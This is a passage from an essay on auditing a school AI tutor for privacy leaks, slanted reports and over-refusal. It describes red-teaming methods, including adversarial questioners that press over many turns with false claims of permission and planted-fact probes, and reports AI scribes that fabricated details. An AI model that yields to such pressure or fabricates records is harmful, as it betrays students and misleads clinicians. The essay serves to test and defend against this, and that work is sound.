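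The group could easily hear from the wrong students. Those with trouble at home are unlikely to volunteer for a committee with other people's parents on it, and two teenagers in a room full of adults may not say much. It would help to let students comment anonymously on a draft, and to give the students a veto over the wording of the notice, since they have to understand it.

Some matters should not be left to a local group. It can't override parents' legal rights or the duty to respond to abuse, and it has little power over a supplier whose product doesn't display the notice. The model's developer does have power over suppliers. OpenAI could require anyone who builds a tutor for children on its models to tell the children who can read what they type, which would extend to students the transparency it promises ChatGPT users. Suppliers would lose some freedom over their designs, but those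 whose schools already follow a written policy would have to show the notice anyway.

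## How to check whether the AI keeps its duties

Maya can read in the school's disclosure policy that her remarks about home stay private, but she can't see whether the AI follows it. To find out, an auditor has to compare the policy with what the AI sends. The auditor needs the policy, the instructions that the school and its supplier gave the model, the records the model could use, and everything it sent to each recipient.

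An auditor who finds a leak needs the instructions to tell whether the model broke a good rule or followed a bad one, and needs the records to learn that nobody ever asked Maya for the reason she "has not given". "Everything" has to include alerts, automatic emails and answers to follow-up questions. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, 2026) describes a privacy breach at a hospital in September 2024. A former employee's unapproved transcription tool recorded patients' details at a meeting, then automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. Checking the notes for accuracy would not have revealed the breach.

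For most of the tests, the auditor can use invented students instead of real ones, with records much like Maya's. The tests can run on a copy of the school's system that has the same model, instructions and access controls.

### Planted facts

The auditor starts by planting private facts that nobody would mention by chance. An invented student might tell the tutor that her parents argue about a green caravan, and mention her brother's stammer in an uploaded essay. Using a different detail in each place shows where a leak came from. The auditor then collects the weekly reports, asks the tutor questions as a parent and as a teacher, and searches every output for the planted details.

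Li and Shi check for leaks by searching for a list of alternative names for each secret, because searching for "caravan" alone would miss "camper". Two other models then look for leaks that the list misses. Li and Shi also discard any run in which the agent crashed before replying, since an agent that sends nothing would otherwise count as having kept every secret.

The auditor also has to look for refusals that reveal that the secret exists, such as "I can't discuss what Maya said about her parents". *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial AI agents, uses separate labels for revealing a stored fact and only confirming that the agent holds it. At Maya's school both would count as leaks, because the policy promises every parent the same refusal.

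The draft policy also bars the report-writing program from opening the chats, which allows a stricter check. The auditor swaps one student's chats for another's and leaves the grades and assignments alone. The reports should then change no more than they do between two runs on the same records. If they change more, information from the chats is reaching the reports, even if no planted fact appears in them.

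### Changing the reader, then the student

To check for slanted wording, the auditor asks the AI to write three reports from the same record, one each for the parent, the teacher and the student. The auditor lists the facts in each version, marks every judgement and guessed cause, and notes who is blamed for the missed work. People who don't know whom each version was written for can then read them and write down what they conclude about the student. If the versions lead them to contradictory conclusions, the wording is distorting the record.

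Models rarely write the same text twice, even with settings meant to make them do so. The auditor therefore first has to generate several reports for the same reader to see how much they vary. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a test for gender bias in models that prioritise emergency patients, measured such variation for the same reason.

It also shows how to vary only the person. The researchers changed a patient's gender and first name together, then only the gender, then only the name, and kept the symptoms and medical history the same. They left out pregnancy, prostate trouble and other conditions where the swap would make no sense. A school could do the same with names common in different ethnic groups. Disability is harder to test, because a deaf student's report may properly include her need for written instructions. The auditor would look for differences that deafness doesn't explain, such as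 lower expectations in algebra.

Suppose the auditor compares 200 pairs of reports that differ only in the student's sex. In 160 pairs the reports are equally favourable, and in the other 40 one is more favourable. Without bias, the male version should be the more favourable one in about half of those 40. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10, in either direction, would happen by chance about once in 450 such audits.

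Matched pairs reveal only the differences the auditor thought to score. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) took a more open-ended look at models' summaries of people's life stories, and found that the summaries emphasised work for Black women and leisure for white women. Psychologists who read the summaries saw similar problems. Larger models sometimes did worse, so a school shouldn't assume that an upgrade will fix a bias. It would be sensible for a few people to read the pairs without a checklist.

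### Guessing what a report leaves out

Searching for planted facts won't find hints that let someone infer those facts. *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) describes a test in which one model questioned another that was handling an insurance claim and held a patient's records. In one conversation, the model handling the claim mentioned that the patient took sertraline, an antidepressant, and the questioner correctly inferred depression. To avoid counting lucky guesses, the researchers had the questioner guess repeatedly from slightly altered copies of the conversation, and recorded a guess only if the same answer kept coming up.

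They also measured how much the conversation changed the questioner's belief. If a guesser gives trouble at home a 10% chance before reading Maya's report and 60% afterwards, the report has leaked a lot, though the guesser still isn't sure. One weakness of the method is that the questioner also guessed a mental health condition for every patient who didn't have one.

An auditor therefore needs a control. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five models answer routine messages on behalf of invented people, such as one about a hotel booking. Each person's file had two versions, one with records of a sensitive condition and one without. A separate model read only the reply and made three guesses about the person. The researchers counted how often the guesses named the condition when the file contained those records, then subtracted how often they named it when the file did not.

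The study scored only tasks that the models could complete without the private records. When told not to overshare, GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the condition in fewer than 1% of cases, but the guesser still identified it in 16% to 25% of cases after the subtraction. A request for a room with a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, for example, can suggest diabetes without naming it. A case counted as a leak if at least one of five replies gave the condition away, so the rate for a single reply would be lower.

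At Maya's school, the auditor could write 100 student records in two versions, one with quarrels in the chats and one without. Suppose the guesser names trouble at home for 30 of the 100 reports based on the first version and 12 of the 100 based on the second. The quarrels then account for a leak of 18 percentage points. The guesser should also have whatever background the real recipient has, because a parent knows when the quarrels started and could match that date to the missed work.

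### Requests the AI should grant

An AI that never told anybody anything would pass all these tests, so the auditor also needs a list of requests that the policy entitles people to make. For example, the parent asks which assignments are missing, the teacher asks which mistakes Maya keeps making, and Maya asks for help with a letter about changing class. The over-refusal rate is the share of these requests that the AI declines or answers incompletely. The auditor should also plant messages that suggest serious danger and check that a person receives the alert.

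Models are poor at noticing that an answer is incomplete. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of clinical notes, models are much better at finding omissions when they check one fact at a time. Asking "Does the report give the Friday deadline?" is more useful than asking "Is the report complete?" Even then, a model can miss an omission if the same fact appears elsewhere in the note.

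*InferPriv* suggests that a school can improve privacy without giving up much usefulness. Telling the models not to overshare reduced hints in all five, while the share of replies that met every task requirement fell by less than three percentage points.

### Persistence and pressure

A parent who gets a refusal may try again, so the auditor has to test whole conversations. In the insurance test by Das and colleagues, ordinary questioners finished their business in two to five exchanges and learned nothing private. An older attack that made a fresh attempt each time got a patient's family history in 15% of cases. Questioners that had up to 100 exchanges and adapted to the answers got it in 65% to 75% of cases.

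In another of their scenarios, a questioner that planned ahead was most likely to succeed after 10 to 20 exchanges, while one that improvised did best at the start. An auditor should therefore try both styles and continue for at least 20 exchanges. When the researchers replaced a small questioner model with a much larger one, success in getting the family history rose from 55% to 90%, so if a school finds no leaks with a weak questioner, that is only weak evidence that its tutor would withstand a stronger one. These tests covered only 20 patients each, and the model being questioned is now old, so a current tutor's rates could be quite different.

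For Maya's school, the simulated parent might begin politely, then claim Maya has given permission, then say the counsellor has already explained everything. The parent should also come back the following week.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose the AI leaks with probability *p* in each trial. The chance of seeing no leaks in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

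(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*.

| Trials with no leak | Upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks this allows in 10,000 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

An AI that passes 300 trials without a leak might still leak as many as 100 times in 10,000 summaries, or not at all. Lowering that upper bound to 10 leaks takes ten times as many trials, which is cheap with invented students but very expensive with human reviewers.

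The formula requires independent trials. If an auditor asks 30 questions about each of ten students, and whether the AI leaks depends mainly on the student's record, the 300 trials give little more information than ten independent ones. With no leaks in ten trials, the upper bound on the leak rate is 26%. An auditor learns more by writing many different records and asking fewer questions about each.

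An AI that leaks confidential information in 1% of its replies will do so at least once in about 18% of conversations with 20 replies, if the replies are independent. The auditor should therefore count each conversation as one trial.

If the auditor finds three leaks in 300 trials, the upper bound rises to about 2.6%. After fixing the cause, the school needs to test the AI on new cases, because passing the old ones would show only that those leaks have stopped. The bound also doesn't cover requests the auditor didn't try, or next month's version of the model.

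### When models do the testing

Thousands of trials are practical only if models play the parents and judge the replies. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, show how much the judge's instructions can affect the result. They ran the same 142 consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial AI scribes and had a model search the 565 notes for errors. That model and one from another company then tried to refute each suspected error that the first had rated important enough to check, and a third model settled disagreements. By this strict standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error.

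The researchers then gave the same reviewing model the same evidence with different instructions. It confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. A supplier could publish either figure, so anyone who reads "our tutor leaks in 2% of cases" needs to see the criteria the judge used to identify a leak.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. Li and Shi found that three judge models agreed on all 60 of the clear cases they tried, but a school would need help with the borderline ones. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can refuse to reveal a secret while the secret still affects features of its output that a judge of the wording never examines. A simulated parent can also be unrealistic, since it never gets tired or embarrassed but lacks a real parent's knowledge of Maya.

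People should therefore check a sample of the judges' decisions. In the study by Fox and colleagues, a physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and a clinician with no part in the study upheld 12 of 12. These samples were small, and even 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate as low as 76%. The physician also judged as real all nine of the suspected errors he or she checked that the reviewers had rated important but rejected. The sample should include replies that passed, because an auditor who checks only what the judge flags will never find such misses.

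### Who should do the auditing

Somebody also has to choose the tests and publish the results, and each candidate has a drawback.

| Auditor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Can test every version before release | Sells the product it is grading |
| School | Knows its own policy and students | May want to protect its staff or its choice of product |
| Outside body | Can compare products without a stake in the result | Depends on others for access, and adds another reader |
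| Regulator | Can often demand access and changes | Slow, and may not name the products |

Suppliers have begun to publish evaluations of their AI scribes, but Fox and colleagues found that none of those they reviewed released the full method behind its numbers. A buyer therefore can't repeat these tests or find out how strict they were.

A buyer that relies on suppliers can end up with AI tools that make mistakes, as happened in Ontario. Before approving 20 AI scribes for doctors, the government's purchasing agency sent every bidder the same two simulated recordings. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, medical evaluators found errors in notes from all 20. Twelve recorded the wrong drug, nine made things up, and 17 missed important details about a patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

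The agency approved them anyway, because accuracy counted for only 4% of the score, compared with 30% for a presence in Ontario. A bidder could have scored zero for accuracy and still passed. The suppliers also produced the notes without the evaluators watching. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have processed each recording several times and submitted the best result. Eleven provided no outside security audit. The agency asked suppliers to describe how they controlled bias but did not ask for test results.

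The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors occurred in testing, not in appointments (Canadian HR Reporter, *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*). The consultant Will Falk told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that people already knew scribes from 2024 made things up, and that every serious user expects doctors to check the notes. Falk is right that the results don't describe current products, but the scoring rules would have let an inaccurate scribe through in any year, and the system did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked a note.

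In 2024 and 2025, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited 28 companies that supply schools, and it published the results in *Edtech examined* (2026). Freeths' *The ICO's EdTech audit*, a law firm's summary, reports that almost 70% of the companies used children's data for their own purposes, such as developing products or training AI, without recognising that this made them legally responsible for it. About 90% of the companies' records of how they processed data lacked required information, and some companies had added AI features without safeguards.

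The regulator made 596 recommendations and the companies accepted 98% of them, according to Government Technology's *ICO warns edtech providers over data protection*. The audits were voluntary, and the regulator received no evidence that the shortcomings had harmed children. It didn't name the companies, and the ICO's *IC-393131-T1Y4* (2025) records that it had already withheld the names from someone who asked for them. Jen Persson of the campaign group Defend Digital Me objected in Schools Week's *Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools* that schools would be "none the wiser" about which products had broken the law. A trade association replied that the audits had found plenty of good practice and that the sector was willing to be open.

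Companies may not volunteer for testing if they expect bad publicity, which is a reason to keep them anonymous. But a school choosing a tutor needs to know which company made it and how that company did. A reasonable compromise would be to give each company a fixed time to correct its faults and then publish its results by name.

Outside bodies are starting to do some of this checking. The EDDS Institute told the UK Parliament that it had audited ten educational platforms on matters including security, safeguarding and children's rights. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports similar work by Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog. Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, has proposed independent audits and simulations in *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* to check whether an agent serves its user as promised. Its examples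 are about shopping, where auditors don't need to read a child's private remarks, as they might when checking a school's AI.

For Maya's tutor, the supplier could run the large tests with invented students and publish the method, while an outside body repeats some of them with cases the supplier hasn't seen. The school would check its own settings. None of the three should decide alone whether the tutor passed.

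### The auditor as another reader

Maya may object that an auditor who reads her chats to check that nobody else has read them also invades her privacy. This objection is serious because an auditor would have to compare about 300 real reports with the students' records to support a 1% bound, and many of those students would have confided something.

Invented records avoid this, but they may be too easy, since real students ramble, joke and misspell things. Fox and colleagues found errors in 43% and 28% of notes from two collections of medical consultations, but in 18% and 14% of notes from two sets of scenarios they wrote themselves. The sets differed in other ways too, but a school that tested its AI only on invented students might well underestimate the AI's problems.

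The school could run the thousands of routine trials on invented records and use a small random sample of real records to check whether the invented ones are realistic. Asking students for permission to use their records would be fairer than choosing without telling them, although those with the most to hide will probably refuse. The auditor should work on the school's own system, copy nothing, and have no other dealings with the students, which rules out anyone who teaches Maya.

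The auditor's notes need as much care as the chats. If the school keeps a note that Maya's report hinted at quarrels, her parents might be able to demand it as an education record, and the audit would then have caused the kind of leak it was meant to detect. Recording only the type of failure and the number of cases is safer. The notice to students should also name the auditor among the people who may read a chat. Some students will then confide less, even if the auditor is perfectly discreet.

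### Oversight between audits

An audit describes a product on the day of the test. Fox and colleagues couldn't get a version number for any of the three scribes they examined. A school should ask its supplier to announce changes to the model, and should repeat the main tests after each change.

It also needs a log of what the AI sends, with the recipient, the time, the records the model opened, the model version and the rule that permitted the message. The log can point to those records instead of copying them. But the draft policy deletes chats after 14 days, so nobody can check older reports against them. Checking a sample of reports every week solves this without keeping the chats longer.

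Maya can catch some errors that an auditor would miss, and under the draft policy she already sees each routine report before it goes out. She should also be able to see the AI's answers when an adult asks about her, but not necessarily the questions, because a parent's question such as "Has she guessed that we are separating?" would reveal the separation to her. In the UK, her right to see her own data gives her another check, and England's guidance for schools now covers requests to see such data, according to the Department for Education's *Data Protection ICO Audit Closure Summary 2025 update* (2025).

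Complaints will reveal some failures, but a lack of complaints doesn't show that the AI is keeping its duties. Maya can't complain about a hint if she doesn't know her teacher noticed it. The school should turn each justified complaint into a new test case, with the personal details changed.

The school should also publish any interests that might influence the tutor, including whether the supplier uses students' chats to improve its products, whether it earns more when students spend longer with the tutor, and whether the school uses the reports to evaluate teachers. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that such disclosure helps only people who have the time and skill to assess it and who have an alternative. Maya can't choose another tutor, so publishing a conflict of interest doesn't replace removing it.

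They also want US developers and deployers to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. Their proposal covers agents that act without authority or depart harmfully from a user's instructions. A school system would need a wider definition of an incident that includes telling the wrong adult what a student said. A regulator that receives reports of the same leak from 40 schools can trace it to the product, while one school may treat a single leak as an isolated accident.
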